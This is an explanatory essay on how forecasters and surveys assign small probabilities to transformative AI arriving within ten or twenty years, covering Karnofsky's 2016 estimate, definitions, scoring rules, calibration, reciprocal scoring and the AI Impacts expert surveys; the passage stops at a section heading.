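# Small probabilities of transformative AI within ten or twenty years: how forecasters and scientists assess them

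## What does it mean to give transformative AI a small probability?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or the industrial revolution did. Since the 2010s, researchers, forecasters and grant-makers have tried to estimate how likely it is to arrive within ten or twenty years. For much of that time, many of their estimates were small, such as 10 percent, 5 percent or sometimes less than 1 percent. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and led it for many years, published a well-known estimate in May 2016. His *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gave the probability of transformative AI within 20 years, or by 2036, as "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness".

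Robustness here refers to the probability estimate, and only indirectly to whether transformative AI will arrive. Karnofsky was fairly confident that a maximally thorough investigation would arrive at a probability of at least 10 percent, and highly confident that it would arrive at one of at least 1 percent. Later restatements omitted these levels of confidence. His colleague Luke Muehlhauser, in the short note *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, simply states a chance of at least 10 percent by 2036 and adds that this view is very contentious.

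### A floor and a ceiling

A 10 percent chance of transformative AI before 2036 is small in the sense that the other outcome is nine times as likely, and a reader can take comfort in that. Karnofsky treated the same number as large. He thought that one chance in ten of a change on the scale of the industrial revolution was a reason to put AI high on a funder's list, and wrote that without it the subject would probably have stayed on the list but lower down. He and the reassured reader may agree on the probability and differ only over what is at stake. Defence planners reason in much the same way as Karnofsky. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, compares AI forecasts with government plans for a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of 11 September 2001, which need planning even if people think them unlikely.

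In a dispute over the number itself, "at least 10 percent" is a lower bound and "below 1 percent" is an upper bound, so the people who defend them need different arguments.

Anyone who argues for a minimum probability must give evidence for it. Karnofsky accepted this, writing that being unable to prove that a probability is very low does not make it reasonably high. He relied on expert surveys, which he distrusted; trends in computing power, which he thought were not very informative; and, above all, long discussions with three young AI researchers, including Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic. The researchers listed the core problems that AI had not yet solved. The list was not clearly long, many items looked as if they might share a solution, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Taken together, the views of the people who worked on the list suggested a probability of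 10 percent or more. Karnofsky said he would have lowered his estimate if the list had been longer and more varied, if his advisers had given lower estimates, if surveys had given much later dates, or if there had been clear evidence that computers were still several decades short of the brain's raw processing power.

That is a fair account of how a lower bound could have failed, but outsiders could not repeat the exercise because the conversations were private, the list was unpublished, and the advisers were Karnofsky's friends, who he admitted were not a representative sample. The 10 percent estimate depends heavily on their judgment. The 1 percent estimate requires only that a handful of broadly useful discoveries might be enough, which Karnofsky believed most experts would consider an open question.

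Someone who puts the probability of transformative AI by 2036 below 1 percent needs a reason to think that nearly every route to it is closed for the whole period, as well as doubts about the case for a higher estimate. One such reason would be a specific obstacle that takes longer than that to overcome. Karnofsky gave an example from outside AI. Growing meat from stem cells involves several hard steps, some with long delays for experiments and regulators, and he put the chance that such meat would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5 percent or lower. He found no comparable list of slow steps for AI. He cited the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, who had compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, but he could find no systematic argument that advanced AI was centuries away.

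People on both sides also appeal to a base rate, which is how often events of the same kind have happened before. The rate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases one chooses to count. Karnofsky counted two epochal transitions in about 10,000 years, one of them in the past 300, and used them only to argue that a third would not be unprecedented. If we convert these counts to rates, two in 10,000 years gives about 0.4 percent for any 20-year stretch, which supports the defender of the ceiling, while one in 300 years gives between 6 and 7 percent. The higher figure is biased upward because one picks the 300-year window knowing that it includes the industrial revolution. The lower figure assumes that the early farming world is a good guide to a world full of laboratories, though Karnofsky thought that each transition had arguably made the next more likely. Both rates count transitions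 of any cause, so neither is a rate for AI in particular.

The numbers come mostly from superforecasters and domain experts. Researchers pick superforecasters for their measured accuracy on short-range questions, usually about geopolitics, and domain experts for their knowledge of the subject, here AI, whatever their forecasting record. Ideally, both would be well calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated person gives 10 percent happens. But AI experts have no track record on human-level AI, as Sarma and colleagues point out. Good calibration on short-range questions also does not guarantee accuracy about something without precedent.

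### An event, a date and a condition

Karnofsky knew that his rough definition left the event loose, so he added a more detailed one, which any of the following would satisfy:

- AI that could do, unaided, all the necessary work of human scientists in developing a technology that goes on to drive a transition as large as the industrial revolution.
- AI that could do the tasks making up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of its wages, at roughly the cost of employing people.
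- AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

He said that even this was far from precise, and that neither definition strictly implies the other. Muehlhauser found that most people who met the phrase misunderstood it, tending to picture too small a change, perhaps because they had heard talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". To correct them, he charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. On these measures, the change after the first industrial revolution is much larger than the effects of the Black Death or the two world wars.

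Others use the term "transformative AI" for smaller changes. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) defined it as AI that replaces humans in at least half of economically useful work, and observed that researchers had not agreed on a threshold. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) compared four existing definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous.

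Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a related term for AI that matches skilled humans across most mental work, though authors differ on the exact threshold. It is usually stricter than transformative AI, since a system could transform science or warfare while lacking many ordinary human abilities. The definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) has changed between surveys. Müller and Bostrom (2016) defined it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, their 2012-2013 survey, as machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Later surveys by the research group AI Impacts define it as unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

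The same group of respondents can give dates decades apart depending on which event they are asked about. In 2018, Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked people at three AI conferences when various systems would have a 10 percent chance of existing. The median answer was 5 years for systems that could together do half of all paid human tasks, and 30 years for a single broad system that could do 99 percent of them.

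Forecasters also have to choose whether to predict when a capability will first exist, when people will use it widely, or when society will visibly change. Under the definitions used by Sarma and colleagues, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. Karnofsky's detailed and rough definitions can also give different results. If some laboratory has a system in 2036 that can do most jobs at a reasonable price, but the economy has barely moved, the detailed definition would be met, while it would still be unclear whether the rough one was. A footnote in Muehlhauser's note settles this only partly. It allows the impact to come later, so long as it is more or less locked in by then, so a judge in 2036 would have to predict later effects in order to score the forecast.

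A date is easier to supply, but it must be fixed, as in "by 2036", because a forecast of "within 20 years" that is renewed each year can never fail. Müller and Bostrom remark that predictions of advanced AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when they are made.

Some forecasts are conditional. Müller and Bostrom told their respondents to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast an AI researcher better than any human "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". If governments or companies do slow down, the forecast no longer applies and can't be counted as wrong. An unconditional probability has to include the slowdown cases too. Suppose the probability is 60 percent if nobody slows down and 10 percent if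 somebody does, and the chance of a slowdown is 30 percent. The unconditional probability is then 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 10, or 45 percent, so two people who quote 60 and 45 percent may hold the same views. Karnofsky stated no such condition, so the natural reading is that his 10 percent already allows for the possibility of a war, a ban or a collapse in funding before 2036.

Without these details, a forecast can't be checked. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions for the coming year with "AGI 2027". Benaich grades his predictions every year, but the report never defines AGI, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?").

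### Three statements that sound alike

People often treat different claims that all include the figure "10 percent" as interchangeable. One person might give transformative AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036. A second might give the same chance by 2036 and add that her median date is 2050. A third might say that if transformative AI ever arrives, there is a 10 percent chance of catastrophe.

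A forecast can be drawn as a curve, F(t), giving the probability that the event has happened by year t. "10 percent by 2036" fixes only one point on the curve, F(2036) = 0.10. If the chance were the same every year, Karnofsky's 10 percent over 20 years would mean about 0.53 percent a year, and the curve would not reach one half until the late 2140s. Someone who expects progress to build on itself could also give 10 percent by 2036 but reach one half by 2050. Karnofsky's 10 percent therefore does not determine a median date, and his post does not give one of his own.

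A median date is the year in which the cumulative probability reaches one half. A median of 2050 therefore puts half of the probability before 2050, though people easily hear it as "not before 2050". It doesn't show how much of the probability lies very early. Müller and Bostrom asked for the years by which respondents saw a 10, a 50 and a 90 percent chance of HLMI. In the 29 replies from a list of the 100 most-cited AI authors, the respondents' median answers were 2024, 2050 and 2070. Among members of the Greek association for AI, they were 2020, 2050 and 2093. Quoting only 2050 would have hidden the early tail, which Karnofsky cited in support of his 10 percent, with the reservation that most respondents had probably answered off the cuff.

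A probability of catastrophe given AI doesn't specify when AI will arrive. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes. The worst outcome, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)", received an average of 18 percent across all groups and 8 percent among the most-cited authors. The chance that AI arrives by some year and then ends in catastrophe is such a figure multiplied by the chance of arrival by that year. A 10 percent chance of arrival would give 1.8 percent with the first figure and 0.8 percent with the second. This calculation only illustrates the method, because its inputs come from different authors and use different definitions. The two probabilities can also vary independently, so a person may think arrival is nearly certain and catastrophe unlikely, or the reverse.

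### Late 2026

By November 2026, many prominent forecasters gave transformative AI a probability far above 10 percent, over periods much shorter than 20 years. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in October that AGI could come in two to three years, down from the five to ten he had given the previous December, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that his co-founder Shane Legg now gives AGI a 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Researchers from the evaluation group METR concluded after 11 weeks inside Anthropic that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, although Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Among the sceptics, Naam uses figures released by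 OpenAI and Google to argue in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than the influential forecasts assume.

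## Can a small probability be shown to be right or wrong?

A single outcome can't show that a forecast of 5 percent was wrong. If the event happens, the forecaster can say she never ruled it out, and if it doesn't, she can say she expected that. Others can test her only by looking at many of her forecasts together, or by comparing her with someone who gave a different number.

### Scoring a forecast

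To measure calibration, a researcher groups a person's forecasts by the probability she stated and counts how often the events in each group happened. If she gave 5 percent to 200 events and 30 of them happened instead of 10, her number was too low. The overall error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency, with larger groups counting for more:

Calibration error = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)²

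Here N is the total number of forecasts, nₖ is the number that gave the probability fₖ, and oₖ is the share of those events that happened.

A forecaster can be well calibrated and still be useless. Where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who says "30 percent" every morning has a calibration error of zero, but nobody can use her forecasts to decide when to carry an umbrella. Researchers therefore also use scores that reward telling events and non-events apart. The two most common are:

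- Brier score = (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better.
- Logarithmic score = ln(f) if the event happens, and ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. Closer to zero is better.

Under both rules, a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probability she really believes. Suppose one person gives an event 1 percent and another gives it 5 percent:

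| Outcome | Brier, 1% forecast | Brier, 5% forecast | Log score, 1% forecast | Log score, 5% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 0.980 | 0.903 | −4.61 | −3.00 |
| It doesn't happen | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | −0.01 | −0.05 |

The 5 percent forecaster scores clearly better if the event happens, and the 1 percent forecaster scores only slightly better if it doesn't. The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most for extreme forecasts. Someone who gave one chance in a million to an event that then happened would have a Brier score of almost exactly 1, hardly worse than the 0.980 for a forecast of 1 percent. The logarithmic score for the same one-in-a-million forecast would be −13.8, and for a forecast of zero it would be minus infinity.

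The likelihood ratio, the probability one forecaster gave the outcome divided by the probability the other gave it, shows the same imbalance. An event favours the 5 percent forecaster by 5 to 1, while a non-event favours the 1 percent forecaster by only 0.99 to 0.95, or about 1.04 to 1. It therefore takes about 39 non-events to cancel one event.

This limits how much we can learn from whether transformative AI arrives by 2036. Suppose an onlooker finds Karnofsky's 10 percent probability of that and a sceptic's 1 percent equally credible today. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, she should be 91 percent confident that Karnofsky's number was the better one. If it doesn't, her confidence in the sceptic's number should rise only from 50 to 52 percent. Other evidence will emerge before then, but the absence of transformative AI will by itself be very weak evidence for the sceptic's number.

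### How many questions it takes

Suppose a forecaster gives each event in a series a 5 percent chance, and none of them happens. A critic who thinks the true rate is lower can, by the usual convention, reject her number once such a run would have had less than a 5 percent chance of occurring if she were right. The chance of n non-events in a row is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 0.05 at n = 59. To reject 1 percent in the same way, the critic needs 299 forecasts, and to reject one in a thousand, nearly 3,000. If one event in the series does happen, rejecting 5 percent requires 93 forecasts instead of 59.

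All these counts assume that the questions are independent, and questions about AI usually aren't. For example, the critic might ask, for each of 59 jobs, whether AI will be able to do it by 2030. The answers all depend partly on whether AI keeps improving at its recent pace. If they depended on nothing else, the critic would in effect have asked one question 59 times, and there would be a 95 percent chance that none of the events happened even if the forecaster were exactly right.

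When questions are partly correlated, statisticians use a rough correction. If the average correlation between n questions is ρ, they carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred questions count as about nine, and adding more would never bring the total above ten. Correlation can also make a good forecaster look terrible. If progress suddenly speeds up, a dozen events to which she gave 5 percent may all happen in the same year because of that one surprise. Asking a thousand people the same question doesn't help either, since there is still only one outcome to check their forecasts against.

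### Calibration below 10 percent and over long periods

Laboratory studies suggest that people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* summarises earlier experiments in which people did this and avoided probabilities close to 0 or 1, a habit that can carry over into a group's average forecast. Part of the cause may be that a probability can't go below zero. Someone who believes the probability is 1 percent can err upward by several points but downward by only one, so random errors push the average up.

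Avital Morris, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (2023), says that people treat a very small probability as zero in most situations, but greatly overestimate it once somebody asks them to think about it. The institute had just run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which superforecasters and experts gave probabilities of global catastrophes. It wanted to find out whether good forecasters can tell one tiny probability from another. It planned to test them in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true chances, and to try asking for comparisons, such as whether a risk is higher or lower than that of being struck by lightning.

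Long-range forecasts with known outcomes are scarce. Open Philanthropy reviewed old forecasts and found that they are often too vague to score, and that the information needed to check them may be secret, untrustworthy or no longer collected. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) provides an unusually useful set. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave rise to the term "superforecaster", asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. By 2022 he could score all the answers.

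Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast well even 25 years ahead. Their average Brier score across all three periods was 0.034, against 0.057 for the generalists. They also beat a rule that always predicted the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in border disputes had no such advantage over generalists. Both groups overestimated proliferation, the specialists less so, and both underestimated border change, though only the 5-year error was statistically significant.

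This is good evidence that some long-range forecasting is possible, but much weaker evidence about probabilities of 1 or 5 percent. Participants could answer only in steps of 0.1, and the researchers told them to round down to zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10 percent. As a result, 65 percent of answers were zeros, and someone who put the chance at 4 percent gave the same answer as someone who put it at one in a million. Tetlock and colleagues say they should have used a finer scale.

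The outcomes were also few and related. For proliferation over 25 years, 5 of 42 questions, or 12 percent, came out positive. Those five came from three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea appear in both the 1988 and the 1997 rounds. Pakistan's tests also followed India's in the same year.

*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a follow-up commentary by the same researchers, gives the average 25-year forecast for each country. The specialists averaged between 1 and 6 percent for Taiwan, Egypt, Japan, South Korea, Germany and Saudi Arabia, and 4 percent for a group of 12 other places. None of these 18 places declared a nuclear weapon. If the forecasts are treated as independent, the specialists' numbers imply a 46 percent chance of that result. The generalists' numbers, which were about twice as high, still imply a chance of about 21 percent. So the record of 18 places over 25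 years is not enough to reject either set of forecasts.

The specialists ranked the countries very well. For a randomly chosen case where a country went nuclear and another where a country didn't, the chance that the specialists had given the first a higher probability was 0.97 at 25 years, compared with 0.89 for the generalists. But a good ranking doesn't show that the probabilities were the right size, because a forecaster who halved all of hers would rank the countries in the same order.

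Tetlock's questions about nuclear war show how much a good score can depend on a single outcome. In 1997 the proliferation specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5 percent on average, while the other forecasters put it at 13 percent. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better, although that outcome was only about 1.09 times as likely under a 5 percent forecast as under a 13 percent one. Tetlock and colleagues then rescored the forecasts as if a nuclear war had broken out before 2007. The specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73 for the others, and the gap would have been wider on the logarithmic score. The researchers recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes because it gives forecasters a strong incentive not to dismiss them.

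They acknowledge that the study was limited because they chose slow-moving questions to give forecasters a chance, and the period turned out to be calm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that the superforecasters in the XPT, by contrast, had earned their reputation on short-range questions.

### Rewarding forecasts before anyone knows the answer

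If a question won't resolve for decades, a forecaster has little reason to work hard on it. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to reward forecasters without waiting for the outcome. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records, splits them into two independent groups, and asks each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Forecasters earn more the closer they get. If a forecaster expects the other group to be careful and accurate, her best strategy is to look for the true answer herself, because she expects their median to be close to it.

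The method has an obvious weakness, which its inventors illustrate with three forecasters who must estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they agree. They could all say 500 million after serious modelling, 100 million after a quick search, or simply zero. In each case, none of them would gain by being the only one to change their answer. The lazy answers can be ruled out only with further assumptions, chiefly that everyone knows at least one participant will do the work whatever happens, and that people who do the work will reach the same answer.

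Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions with checkable answers. They randomly assigned forecasters to reciprocal scoring, ordinary Brier scoring or a control group with no accountability for accuracy. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. In another study, superforecasters used the method to rank 13 American policies by their effect on deaths from COVID-19. The paper was a preprint without peer review.

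These results support using the method to get honest effort out of forecasters, but they do not show that it works for rare or distant events. In the version that Karger and colleagues propose, the prize depends on the squared distance from the other group's median, so a forecaster who says 1 percent when the median is 0.1 percent loses almost nothing. The method also rewards a forecaster for leaving out of her answer anything she knows that the other group doesn't. The inventors reply that in a large tournament someone else will probably find the same information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 percent. That argument works for an obscure article in a foreign language, but hardly for unpublished results inside an AI company, which outsiders can't find by looking harder.

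### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The best-known case against using such numbers is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They discuss the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that a probability can provide one only if it rests on past cases, a reliable theory or the forecaster's record. They think all three are missing.

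Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from earlier accidents among similar drivers. For extinction by AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is relevant to whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory can sometimes provide an estimate when there are no comparable past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe in modern times, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. There is no comparable physical model for AI, which depends on technical progress and politics. For example, people who estimate the computing power that AGI would need often assume that it must match the human brain, and then have to guess how much computation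 the brain does.

The remaining evidence is the forecaster's record. If someone who had predicted many elections correctly announced, without evidence, that aliens would land within a year, her record on elections would be no reason to believe her. Narayanan and Kapoor add a statistical argument. They imagine a forecaster, F, who always knows the true probability, and another, G, who also knows it but never forecasts below 1 percent. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F and G answer different questions. Being 95 percent sure that F would score better would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a habit of overestimating tail risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

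This conclusion is too strong, because the huge numbers come largely from the set-up. F and G disagree on only one question in a hundred, and since they answer different questions, chance affects their scores far more than the difference between them does. If they answered the same questions, all with true chances below 1 percent, a rough calculation suggests that the logarithmic score would separate them after about a thousand. If the true chances were one in a million, a run of 299 independent non-events would be enough to reject G's 1 percent. A determined tournament organiser could find that many questions, but not several hundred independent ones that resemble human extinction by AI, so the alien example is the stronger part of the argument.

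Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that reciprocal scoring helps. Its defenders assume that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, but this is not true if there is hardly any evidence to find. And future participants can now start from the published XPT medians and adjust a little, so the estimates may converge without anyone having learned anything.

### The reply, and how far each side gets

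Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), argues that people who refuse to give numbers still express degrees of belief, only less clearly. He imagines experts who report that a Mars landing before 2050 is "very unlikely". The phrase could mean 5 percent or 25 percent, and a space agency might act differently in each case. He also argues that a probability does not measure knowledge, so giving a number does not imply knowing more than anyone does. A coin known to be fair and a coin that may be biased in an unknown direction both have a 50 percent chance of landing heads. Readers can ask separately how much evidence supports a number, and Karnofsky provided that information when he attached "moderate robustness" to his 10 percent.

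Alexander accepts that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than those about Mars, but he thinks a number is still the best way to express a lightly held opinion. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, a product manager at the forecasting platform Metaculus argues that numbers also let people keep track of who has been right about AI.

The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor "largely agree" with Alexander that one may give probabilities to unique events, but they object that these particular numbers are too poorly supported to guide policy. Even without a figure, though, a government that declines to restrict AI acts as if the risk were too small to justify restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor make a judgment of this kind themselves when they say that restrictions on AI development would probably increase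 the risk of extinction. One reader commented under their essay that if the forecasts are so unreliable, it's hard to see how anyone could be confident of that.

Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection still holds for extinction. No forecaster has a relevant record, and none can acquire a complete one, because nobody would be left to score the event. Each year that humanity survives slightly favours whoever gave the lowest number, and no outcome that anyone could record would count against that forecaster. Alexander's reply explains why people should state their numbers, but not why anyone should trust those numbers. The objection applies equally to low numbers, since a claim of "below 1 percent" lacks the same evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor deal with this by placing the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI. That is a principle about how governments should treat their citizens,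 and a person could accept it while believing that the risk is high.

Their objection is much weaker against forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Their doubts about theory still apply, because the comparison with the brain is a way of making those forecasts. But they accept that someone who has correctly predicted earlier AI milestones deserves more trust about later ones. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, similarly expect the most useful participants in long-range tournaments to be people who update well over short periods, rather than visionaries.

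Forecasts about AI are hard to check partly because the milestones people can score are often not the ones they care about. When Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, Metaculus gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the forecast, but the question defined parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they thought passing those exams was weak evidence of whether AI would replace workers. Few long-range forecasts about AI have also reached their target dates. Sarma and colleagues count this among the field's main weaknesses.

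Still, if transformative AI arrives, people will probably be around to notice, and forecasters who gave it a 1 percent chance can score badly. They can also score badly earlier, on their forecasts of milestones. If one forecaster gives each of two unrelated events a 1 percent chance, another gives each 5 percent, and both events happen, the evidence favours the second forecaster by 25 to 1.

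## How are the probabilities obtained, and how far does the wording move them?

A forecaster can be scored only on the number she gives, and people give different numbers for the same event depending on how the question is asked. AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 show this clearly. The organisers asked about nearly the same event in several ways and gave each version to a random part of the sample, so large differences between the answers come from the questions rather than the people.

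### Who answers the AI Impacts surveys

The organisers try to contact everyone who published in the previous year at leading AI venues. These were two machine-learning conferences up to 2022, and have been five conferences and a journal since 2023. For the 2023 survey they collected 20,066 email addresses, of which 1,607 failed. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 2,778 people replied, or 15 percent of those with working addresses. The organisers offered $50 for each reply, after comparing about a thousand paid invitations with a thousand unpaid ones.

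A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who didn't reply would have answered differently. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, defends them in *FAQ*. She says the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people worried about AI had no special reason to take part. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to reply and expected human-level AI earlier, so correcting for that difference would have made the forecast dates slightly earlier.

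A bigger limitation is that few of these researchers had thought much about the question. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), the journal article on the 2022 and 2023 surveys, report that only 7.6 percent of respondents had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. Enthusiasts are therefore unlikely to have produced the results. It also means that most of the dates come from people who know the technology well but formed their estimates while answering the survey.

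### Three answers and a curve

Respondents to the surveys estimate when something will become feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it. Each respondent gives three points on a probability curve. Half get the fixed-probabilities version and say how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half get the fixed-years version and give the probability that the event will have happened within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years.

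The organisers then fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points. For every calendar year, they average the probabilities on all the curves. The 2023 survey produced these results:

- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines outdo people at every task: 10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047.
- Full automation of labour, meaning that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people: 10 percent by 2037 and 50 percent by 2116.

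Whether the question fixed the years or the probabilities had a large effect by itself. The 50 percent point for HLMI was 17 years away among people who were given probabilities and named the years, but 34 years away among people who were given years and named the probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers.

The answers people typed in show what happens at the low end. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, published them in a reanalysis of the 2023 data:

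| Answers in 2023 | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Average probability within 10 years | 18% | 6% |
| Median probability within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Average probability within 20 years | 35% | 12% |
| Median number of years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Median number of years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |

Respondents asked for the probability of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within ten years typically said 10 percent, while those asked when the probability would reach 10 percent typically gave a date only five years away.

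Averages and medians also differ widely, above all for full automation. Half of those who supplied probabilities put the chance of it within 20 years at 2 percent or less, but the average was 12 percent because a minority gave very high answers. The published "10 percent by 2037" is an average of this kind, and the typical AI researcher put the chance far lower when asked with this wording.

Adamczewski prefers the median to the average but has very little confidence that it is better. A third method, the geometric mean of the odds, gives more weight to extreme answers. If two people answer 1 percent and 10 percent, the ordinary average is 5.5 percent and the geometric method gives 3.2 percent. If the first person changes her answer to 0.1 percent, the ordinary average falls only to 5.05 percent, while the geometric method falls to 1.0 percent. The ordinary average is therefore almost unaffected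 by whether a person thinks an event unlikely or nearly impossible. The geometric method can't replace it here, because many respondents answered exactly 0 or 100 percent, and a single zero can make the group's figure zero.

Curve-fitting matters much less. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through every point, the combined forecast hardly changed. This test is relevant to small probabilities because a gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters and generally can't pass through three points. He found that when the fit was bad, the curve missed the 10 or the 90 percent point, never the 50 percent one.

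He also pooled the answers about tasks and occupations to show how widely people disagreed. For 2048, a quarter of the pooled forecasts were below 1 percent and a quarter were above 60 percent. Part of that spread comes from the wording, and he concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the matter undefined or unstable.

### All tasks or all occupations

AI Impacts carried out its latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026) reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10 percent. They analysed 1,580 replies after excluding those from people they had invited by mistake. The organisers think the sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues the survey draws its names from.

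The years in which the combined forecast reached 50 percent are:

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and by 18 years over the next two surveys. In 2023, respondents from the original two conferences held much the same opinions as the full sample, so the change that year did not come from inviting researchers from more venues.

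The gap between the columns is very hard to explain. An occupation consists of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation too. The probability of full automation by any given year should therefore be at least as high as the probability of HLMI, but respondents in all four surveys put it far lower. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a blog post on the 2023 results, Zvi Mowshowitz wonders whether researchers really expect AI that does everything better than people to exist for generations without automating every occupation, and suspects they chose not to think too hard about it.

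Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they point to two differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. This can't explain much of the gap, because respondents would have to think a disruption that rules out HLMI about 93 percent likely to turn 30 percent within 20 years into 2 percent.

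The other difference is a more promising explanation. Before answering about full automation, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Somebody who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than somebody who has read a one-sentence definition. It is less clear which of them is thinking better, because concrete examples can correct a careless answer but can also focus attention on whatever today's machines do badly.

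Answers to another question give some support to the earlier dates. The organisers asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human level since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, compared with direct forecasts of 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation. The median area reaching human level is a different event, though, because machines can do every task only when the slowest area has caught up.

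A writer citing the 2023 survey can therefore report that the typical AI researcher gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance within ten years, or no chance at all, depending on whether the writer uses the answers about HLMI or those about full automation. In practice people cite the HLMI answers. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that referred to the survey and found seven that gave either date. Six of them gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

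The survey can't support either a floor of 10 percent or a ceiling of 1 percent, because the estimate is ten times higher when the question is about tasks than when it is about occupations. Grace lists the inconsistency of experts' predictions first among the survey's weaknesses and recommends treating the results as rough estimates. She defends publishing them on the grounds that a large group of informed people often guesses better than whoever is making the decision.

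### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

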